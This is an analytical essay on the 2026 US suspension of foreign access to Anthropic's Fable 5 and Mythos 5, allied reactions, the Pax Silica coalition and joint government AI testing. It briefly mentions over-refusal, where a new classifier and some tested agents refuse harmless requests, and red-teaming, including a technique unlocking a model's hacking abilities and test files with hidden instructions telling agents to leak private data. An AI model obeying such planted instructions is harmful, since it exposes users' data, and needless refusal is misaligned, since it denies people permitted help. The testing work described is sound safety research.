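The government had reason to worry about Fable 5. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. If the safeguards failed, anyone with an account might gain much of the capability that the company had reserved for trusted partners. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the model's full hacking abilities. The law firm Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had a basis in public evidence.

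There is also a case for acting quickly and for applying the ban worldwide. An attacker who gets into a power grid may do damage long before officials finish a review, and the voluntary process from Trump's June order did not exist yet. If the ban had covered only Chinese and Russian users, they could easily have evaded it through a front company in another country, as the trade in smuggled Nvidia chips shows.

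Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said the software flaws the model had found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, foreign intelligence services could already do everything in Amazon's report with a model that US officials cannot withdraw.

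Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that no developer could release anything if every small weakness led to a recall. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

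Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. But about 100 security professionals, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, also asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at this work. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the danger is more convincing than the government's. The government could have settled the matter by publishing its own tests, at least in summary.

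Nationality was a poor test of who would misuse the models. An American criminal could have exploited the weakness as easily as a foreign one. The order also took a defensive tool away from hospitals and banks in allied countries. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that the administration wanted both to sell advanced chips to China and to keep the best models from Britain (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

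### The G7 asks for an exemption

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in the French town of Evian three days after the order. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the difference in treatment, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). At the opening dinner, several delegates discussed a way round the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick. A limited number of "trusted partners" would get access to American frontier models. These could be countries or companies, according to the diplomats who described the idea to Reuters.

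The difference matters to an ally because its government can decide which hospitals and banks most need protection if the partner is a country, while American officials can choose among companies one by one if the partners are companies, as they did with SK Telecom. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination and asked financial and cybersecurity officials to study the risks of frontier AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders did not publicly settle whether the partners would be countries or companies.

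President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that these models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He said he had pleaded forcefully with the Americans not to keep the technology to themselves. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Newsday (2026)). He discussed his options directly with Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), but Amodei could offer little because Lutnick's letter bound him too.

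The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the potential of the new technology "should be available for all countries" (The National (2026)). Ursula von der Leyen was more diplomatic, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and arguing that European access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. An unpatched flaw in a Frankfurt bank can also cost a New York bank money. A White House official answered only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies" (Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*).

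The G7 does not seem to have got its members an exemption. Eleven days after the dinner, the approved list for Mythos 5 contained American organisations.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, said that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects they disagree on, and predicted they would talk on the sidelines. The State Department's cyber bureau did not plan to send anyone because it was reorganising, according to Stanciuc's report.

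Democratic Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would go partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models. At the same time, a State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". Allies would find this hard to do if Washington might withdraw the leading models without notice.

### Building and buying alternatives

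Most of the European and Asian alternatives predate the ban. Mistral already had an alliance with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop military AI. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that Japan's government planned to spend about a trillion yen (more than 6 billion dollars) over five years on a home-grown model, with SoftBank among the companies involved. In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams, one led by SK Telecom, to compete to build a national model.

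The ban strengthened the argument for these projects but did not make them any better at finding software flaws. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 leaders that democracies should aim to make the world's second most capable AI as well as the best. China currently holds second place. South Korea hedged, and five days after the order its science ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic, which opened an office in Seoul the same day and named SK Telecom as a local partner.

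Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch one off once a company has downloaded it. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer these models "at least on the margin" as more governments seek independence in AI. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compares them to the cheap telecoms equipment that won Huawei customers abroad, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

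The available figures show that Chinese models were popular before the ban, but not how allies reacted to it. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found in 2025 that Chinese developers had 17 per cent of downloads of new models over the previous year, compared with just under 16 per cent for American developers. Download counts do not show who uses a model for serious work, and one company can download the same model many times.

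Allied governments are also wary of Chinese AI. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in some way in early 2025, mostly because of worries about data. Running an open-weight model on domestic servers avoids sending data to China, but the model may still give censored answers or contain hidden flaws. A German ministry is more likely to keep such a model as a backup than to replace Claude with it, but even a backup makes another American threat to cut off access less frightening.

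Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who wants allies to adopt American AI, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". He has a fair point about quality, since a dozen national models would probably all be worse than the American ones. But the June order gave European officials their best argument yet for accepting worse models. When BIS tried to ration chips in 2025, it reassured countries that their people could still use American AI over the internet. In 2026, those people could not use Anthropic's best models for 18 days.

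### The rules since July

No public rule now sets out which American models an ally may use. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the executive order lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get a model early. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to choose these partners itself, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

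OpenAI's experience suggests that government approval is a real requirement, whatever officials call it. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it launched with a small group whose names it had shared with the government, and released the model widely only after the administration consented on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank is critical of Trump, but OpenAI's announcement supports the main facts.

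In early August officials previewed the finished framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The framework exempted open-weight models, but officials were considering including them (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). If they do, allies may find American open-weight models less attractive as a backup. There is no sign of a separate arrangement for Google's models, and Google has not had a public dispute like Anthropic's.

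In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House was still keeping the framework secret. Companies were eager to become trusted partners but unsure how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The process is formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Commerce Department can still withdraw foreign access when it sees fit, as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

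No ally appears to have guaranteed access to U.S. AI models. American officials could write a guarantee, as they exempted more than 30 countries by name from the chipmaking controls of December 2024. A similar list for AI models would let a Dutch hospital or a Japanese bank make plans that rely on them, even if a later administration could change the list. Washington would lose some freedom to act quickly, and it would have to trust those governments to keep the models away from Chinese users.

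Britain's position has become less secure, although it was among the first countries to test Mythos. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that looks for dangers in new models, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. By late September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute could test them, on the grounds that both companies are American (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

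## Pax Silica: a US-led coalition for AI supply chains

Thirteen days after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, the State Department opened a summit in Washington to bring more governments into Pax Silica, an AI coalition named after the Latin word for peace and the silicon in chips. Its founder, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, previously worked at Google, advised Palantir's chief executive and wrote a book on the technology contest with China, according to the Hudson Institute.

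Pax Silica is the department's main attempt to compete with China through an alliance. Its members say they will work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, and depend less on unreliable suppliers. None of the three texts they have signed so far obliges them to do anything specific.

### Who has joined

The founding meeting took place in Washington on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) names seven founding signatories, including Israel. Heidlage and Kolluru's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, written at the time, says that Israel, the Netherlands and the UAE took part without signing, so Israel may have signed slightly after the others. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, attended as observers.

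| When they signed the founding declaration | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| January to early June 2026 | Qatar, UAE, India, Sweden, Philippines, Finland |
| Around the June 2026 summit | European Union, Germany, Netherlands, Greece (possibly earlier), Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |

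The table has 22 names. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) also calls Norway a member, which would make 23. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, so at least two are probably missing from the table.

Press counts of Pax Silica's signatories vary for several reasons. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven for the December launch, apparently including governments that signed in the next few months. In June the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, announced nine new signatories, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten. Some writers gave a new total of 24 and others 25. The difference is probably the EU, which signed in its own right but is not a country. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts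 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan".

The larger figure of 35 countries comes from a separate statement on AI policy that governments signed at the June summit. Middle East AI News reported that Pax Silica had grown to 35 countries, but noted in the same article that Bahrain had signed the statement without being admitted to the coalition.

Taiwan has never been a full member, although TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors there. American officials called it a "guest contributor" at the founding, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. In June it was a "non-signatory participant" and sent a deputy minister of digital affairs (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and some would probably hesitate to sign alongside it for fear of Chinese retaliation. Taiwan can therefore attend the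 discussions but cannot withhold its signature if it dislikes the result.

The UAE and Qatar are full signatories, although neither is a democracy. Kazakhstan is not a democracy either. Amodei's entente, by contrast, would start with democracies and require its members to reject AI-powered repression. Pax Silica's founding declaration has no such political condition. Its signatories describe good partners as "reliable" and "trusted", and the closest they come to a test is a commitment to fair market practices.

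The Gulf states bring capital and cheap energy, and the UAE has also tried to earn trust. In February 2026 G42, the Emirati AI company, proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News describes this as a replacement for periodic audits. If outsiders could check the data, the system might reassure American officials more than a statement of shared values would. But G42 would be reporting on itself, and the proposal covers only chips inside its own data centres, so it would not track any that never arrive.

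### What the founding declaration promises

The *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025 is little more than a page long. Its signatories encourage partnerships across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals refining and energy to chips, networks, frontier models and software. They want private companies to do most of the investing. They also say they will coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, common complaints about Chinese industry, but do not name China.

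The declaration uses weak verbs throughout: governments "recognize", "encourage", "believe" and "seek", and they "intend" to strengthen their cooperation on security. The sentence most relevant to export controls is about cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" that protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own policy. The Dutch government could sign the declaration in good faith and still allow ASML's engineers to service machines in China.

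For a country that buys AI, the most valuable commitment is probably that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, so they could fail to provide access without breaking a promise. The US government also used the verb "endeavor" about chip exports in its 2025 trade statement with the EU. On 26 June, the second day of the Washington summit, Lutnick restored access to Anthropic's strongest model for approved organisations, all of which were American.

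The declaration also creates no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for disputes. If the United States and Japan disagreed about whether a product was too sensitive to sell, they would have to settle it somewhere else.

### The June statement on AI policy

The second text is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which MLex and others call a declaration. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

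It is mostly about how governments should treat AI companies, and it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and want to make it easier for start-ups to build and deploy AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and they want more cross-border venture capital. They favour both open and closed models.

MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. That describes its purpose fairly, but the commitment has little force because the signatories did not define pro-innovation regulation. The European Commission could argue that its Digital Markets Act is pro-innovation because it opens Google's products to smaller competitors, and Greer, the US trade representative, could use the same sentence to argue that the Act is not.

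The signatories also say they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. The word "jointly" matters because the American AI Exports Program already promotes packages led by American companies. If Korean memory makers or European software companies get a real share of the sales, the coalition would offer them more than a chance to be customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubted this in March, writing that Pax Silica appeared to be the front end of an effort to promote the American stack.

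### The San Francisco Declaration

The third text has fewer signatories and is closer in subject to export controls. On 15 November 2026, at what Helberg called a Founders Retreat, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the declaration reflects a fear of hostile actors gaining military and intelligence advantages from key technologies.

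The signatories treat economic security as part of national security and agree to jointly protect "sensitive technology" and "critical infrastructure." According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, sensitive technology includes software, materials and technical knowledge, as well as the parts, raw materials and manufacturing methods needed to produce them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, logistics networks, communications, energy systems and digital platforms.

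*美國與其他九個國家簽署保護人工智能技術的宣言* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes the last item more narrowly, as the digital platforms that manage this infrastructure. The difference could matter a great deal to Europeans. Software that schedules ships in Rotterdam would be covered under either reading, but a general cloud service or an online marketplace might be covered only under the wider one.

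These categories show what the governments care about, but a customs officer could not enforce them. American chip controls work because they set numerical limits, such as the performance threshold that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under. Nearly everything in a chip factory is a material, a part or a piece of technical knowledge, so someone still has to decide which of these a Japanese company may sell to China. The ten governments have not agreed on a common list. They also have not set up a legally binding joint system of export controls, as the ifeng article points out, and Radar Digital notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

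Instead, the governments proposed five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists by subject:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The last group is the most natural place to write a common control list, if the members want one. The first group could draw the coalition into the dispute over European digital rules. Bureaucracy Times found that the declaration does not specify how the members will carry out any of this work.

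### Whether Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission signed

All ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by February 2026, and none is in the EU. The *Financial Times* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within days. ifeng, citing the newspaper on Monday 16 November, said this would happen that week. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says "next week", probably because the original report appeared on the Sunday.

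No report had confirmed by early December that any of the four had signed. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still described the signatories as the United States and nine others. This is weak evidence that none of the four had signed, since a later signature could have attracted little attention. But the State Department publicised the first ten signatures at once and would have had strong reason to publicise these.

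The second half of November was also an awkward time for Europeans to sign. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was opposing the MATCH Act, and on 25 November Greer proposed a new tariff on the EU. It is not known whether either dispute delayed their signing. The missing signatures matter because of what these countries make, as the Nvidia H200's supply chain shows.

| Part of the H200's supply chain | Partner | Founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
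|---|---|---|---|
| Coating machines, resist and wafers | Japan | Signed | Signed |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Signed | Signed |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | Signed | No confirmed signature |
| Mirrors for those machines | Germany | Signed | No confirmed signature |
| Making the processor | Taiwan | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

The ten governments have therefore promised to protect a supply chain whose two hardest steps to replace, EUV lithography and the most advanced chipmaking, are mostly in places that have not made the same promise. Both places already restrict exports under their own laws, so Chinese buyers do not have unrestricted access. But without their commitment, the coalition's most security-focused text adds little protection where the American lead is most vulnerable.

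### The fund and the Panama cargo scheme

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more, which is one reason to want the UAE and Qatar as members. Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

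Even if fully funded, the fund would be only a thousandth of the 250 billion dollars that Taiwanese companies promised to invest in America, and it would not have bought two EUV machines at 2018 prices. The money could still be useful in mining, where a modest loan guarantee or a feasibility study sometimes decides whether a bank will lend. But it will not win much loyalty from governments that the Commerce Department is asking for hundreds of billions of dollars.

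The second project concerns cargo. Helberg announced PaxPass, a scheme for verifying shipments, at the June summit, according to Focus Taiwan. In August the State Department invited bids for a related platform in Panama, the "Silicon Highway". The system would compare a shipment's manifest, customs declaration and shipping records, and use cryptography to check that nobody had altered them. AI software would then estimate the shipment's risk. For example, if the manifest listed ten servers but the customs declaration listed twelve, officers could open that container first. Goods from approved shippers could go through faster.

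This is among the more practical ideas in Pax Silica, because smugglers of AI chips rely on false paperwork and intermediate ports. It would also give the platform's operator a detailed view of other countries' trade. Panama's customs service would keep its legal authority over cargo, but the software would influence which companies have to wait. Bureaucracy Times asks who could see the data, how a company could correct a mistake and what would happen to shippers that did not get trusted status. The State Department's guidance to bidders does not answer all of these questions.

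The funding is also unclear. The department described a commitment of up to 50 million dollars for both the Panama trial and a possible extension to other countries. The public notice allowed up to three awards of up to 50 million each, but listed the estimated total funding as zero. Bidders had only eight days to apply. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence that a winner had been chosen or that work had started, though it cautions that this does not rule out either.

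### The industrial hub in the Philippines

The Philippines joined in April 2026, and its government set aside 4,000 acres (about 16 square kilometres) on the island of Luzon for an "Economic Security Zone", which Asia Society (2026) describes as the coalition's first "AI-native" industrial hub. For the United States, the hub would put factories in a treaty ally with large nickel reserves. The Philippines exports most of the nickel it mines as raw ore, and the hub appeals to it as a way to do more of the processing and manufacturing at home.

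Many Filipinos object to the project. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands protested against it in November, although that figure comes from a small local site in California and needs better confirmation. The United States kept large military bases on Luzon until 1992, when it left after the Philippine Senate voted to end the lease, so a large American-backed zone there was likely to raise questions about sovereignty. Even after signing a declaration, a government needs years of local consent to build on 16 square kilometres.

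Singapore and the Philippines were still Southeast Asia's only signatories in June, and Asia Society sees the region's other governments as hedging. Malaysia and Thailand want American chips and data centres, but they also trade heavily with China and may see little reason to join a group that promises them nothing definite.

### Helberg's case and the French one

Helberg argues against national self-sufficiency because of how chips are made. He told the *Financial Times* that the technology to design a chip, the equipment to make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He thinks the San Francisco Declaration matters because its signatories accept shared responsibility for securing all these steps. No European sovereignty programme could reproduce the whole chain at a reasonable cost, so Helberg thinks Europeans would gain more from protecting it together than from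 copying parts of it.

French critics see the same arrangement as dependence. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Euronews as reporting that France has been among the loudest sceptics. France reportedly described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe" that contradicts the EU's sovereignty policy. France itself has apparently not signed, though the Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU.

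"Colonize" is too strong a word for a text that the Commission calls a political statement without legal force. The Commission signed the declaration on 25 June, three weeks after presenting its sovereignty package, so it evidently thinks the two are compatible. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the coalition as a source of new opportunities for European business. Signing also gave European officials a place in the discussions and required almost nothing of them. Because the text isn't binding, governments with opposite aims can join the same coalition, which helps explain how Pax Silica grew so fast.

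The French objection is stronger on the question of who decides. If the supply chain is a shared responsibility, as Helberg says, a Dutch minister could ask for a say over American sales of H200s to China as fairly as American officials ask for one over Dutch machines. But the founding declaration gives the Dutch no such say.

Some EU governments worry instead that the November text is too broad. According to ifeng, they fear that American-proposed rules could limit Europe's technology policy and its freedom to regulate. A broad text could affect European ports, for example. The Chinese state shipping company COSCO owns most of the company that runs the Greek port of Piraeus and nearly a quarter of a container terminal in Hamburg. If protecting critical infrastructure came to mean removing Chinese owners, Greece and Germany could face expensive demands that have little to do with AI chips.

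### Beijing's response

Responding to the San Francisco Declaration the next day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and said governments should not divide it by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". Ding Chun, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times in June that Europe could end up having to buy more American products and follow American rules that apply beyond US borders.

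The charge of exclusivity is accurate, since one of the coalition's purposes is to keep some technology from China. It is less persuasive coming from China, whose own restrictions on critical mineral exports gave many countries their best reason to join. Ding's warning deserves more attention than the official slogans, because the Dutch government, which has no interest in helping Chinese propaganda, makes a very similar complaint about the MATCH Act.

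### Whether a coalition without rules can work

American and European experts have worried more that Pax Silica will achieve too little. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, complained of unclear membership criteria and vague commitments, and doubted that an "America First" government could build an alliance that benefits everyone. Bean lists similar criticisms and adds the absence of Canada and Mexico, but considers the coalition the best-placed group of its kind. Canada's absence is especially odd because the country is a democracy with large mineral reserves and attended the founding meeting as an observer.

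Pax Silica could still work without legal force. CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, had no treaty, and the Dutch and Japanese introduced their controls in 2023 after an unpublished understanding. But CoCom had common lists and gave every member a veto over the most sensitive exceptions, and Pax Silica has neither. The veto probably made the restrictions easier for allies to accept because it applied to the United States as well.

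American policy outside the coalition has already undercut it twice. Trump approved H200 sales to China four days before the founding meeting. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argued at the time that the approval did not fit the stakes American officials had described.

Singapore had a similar experience. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department added it to the list of countries where advanced chips need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Singapore had by then signed two Pax Silica declarations, but this did not exempt it.

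## Joint safety testing and the AI summits

Several Pax Silica members also work together on AI safety, through a separate network of government institutes that test AI models. Joint testing is much less of a burden on allies than export controls are. No company loses a sale when Japanese and British researchers compare test methods, whereas ASML loses a customer when the Dutch government refuses a licence. Testing also puts little of the United States' lead at risk, because testers need to use a model but don't need to know how to build one. If Washington struggles to cooperate even on testing, it will probably find more burdensome kinds of cooperation, such as export controls, harder still.

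### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea later set up their own.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Sixteen companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By early 2026, several of them had not published the safety plans they promised, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

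The Biden administration hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the members as "technical organisations", and they have no power over each other's laws.

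### The refusal in Paris

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American delegation gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President J. D. Vance said in his speech that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also criticized European digital rules and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states.

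Britain's reasons were different. Its government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Within days it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Christina Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, agreed with Vance on much of this, including the threat from Chinese AI and the cost of heavy regulation. But in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025), she counted 20 mentions of "America" in his speech and one of "collaboration". Washington had also barred some of its own AI policy staff from the summit, including one who had planned a panel there. Knight wanted the administration to keep leading the network, because American officials could use it to influence other countries' rules before those rules hurt American companies.

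In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept its testing work but also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Tests like these can help the United States compete, since they give a foreign hospital or bank a reason to pay for an American model.

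### The third joint test

The network ran small joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a larger one on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks for a user. Of the network's ten members, all except the United States took part in the larger test. The members published its first results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

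Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. The teams gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Model A was a large closed model, and Model B was a smaller open-weight one.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others began with an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In others, the user was careless, for example asking the agent to post a set of tweets that included a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do any real damage.

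Human reviewers marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Model A passed 46 per cent of the time on average and Model B 23 per cent. The highest pass rates for either model on any one risk were only 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the previous exercise, which tested conversation instead of actions. These figures probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because reviewers also failed an agent for refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, for being unable to use its tools. Each result also came from a single run. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate near 50 per cent by about eight points either way.

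The most useful results came from people who knew the languages. In tests on private information, Model B scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined the agent's actions and concluded that it scored better because it was worse at carrying out the harmful instructions in Farsi, not because it was more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more competent in it, a problem that an English-only test would have missed.

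The teams also tried using two other AI models as judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and that they were usually too lenient. The institutes therefore cannot yet rely on AI models to do the judging.

Britain led the tests on hacking. British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on 119 exercises. They started with ten attempts at each exercise, then changed one setting at a time. For the 40 hardest exercises they used code that CAISI had written, although CAISI did not take part.

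Doubling the amount of text the models could process hardly improved their results. Faults in the tests were a bigger problem. In one exercise, the instructions misnamed a file, and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. The researchers found signs of missing files, broken connections or similar faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's.

The models were also inconsistent. One solved 45 of the 79 easier exercises on some attempts but not on others, so the number of attempts allowed can greatly affect a test's result. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If an institute allows ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. An institute that allows only one attempt might call the model weak, while one that allows ten might call it dangerous, although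 both tested it correctly.

### How the institutes used the results

The members used the joint tests to improve their methods, not to judge particular products. They kept the models anonymous, so a bank could not use the results to choose between them. There is no sign that any company changed a model in response to the tests.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member. The new name describes the work fairly well, and it probably made staying easier for the US administration, which disliked the old one.

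The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which is for independent organisations that test AI. It covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and finding faults, so it deals with many of the problems that the third exercise exposed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the joint guidance also builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. American methods therefore still influence how allies test AI, and the United States gives up almost nothing for that influence.

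### What the United States signed in New Delhi

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the same speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he announced an American initiative on standards for AI agents and offered loans and technical volunteers to countries that buy American AI.

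These positions are consistent. Kratsios was rejecting international bodies that could tell the United States what to do, and he named the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance as one forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". Technical standards differ because American officials can choose their partners, American companies can write much of the text, and compliance is voluntary.

The United States then signed the summit's declaration. The official list of signatories from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. China, Russia and Iran are on it, but Taiwan is not. The signatories mostly "take note of" voluntary projects and do not mention frontier models, which were the main subject at Bletchley.

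| Summit | Subject of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Serious risks from frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Cooperation on safety science | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is plausible, but signing is weak evidence because signatories committed to so little. The network's guidance is better evidence because members had to agree on something people could use.

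Staying out of international forums can also weaken American influence. Trump has ordered officials to get American standards and governance models adopted worldwide. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for other countries to copy, and that it has been leaving the bodies where governments discuss such rules. China has held AI workshops for participants from more than 40 countries.

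### The dispute over British testing

American companies have often let British researchers test their models before release. That changed in September 2026, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked that American officials test models first. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to American organisations, according to Stan.

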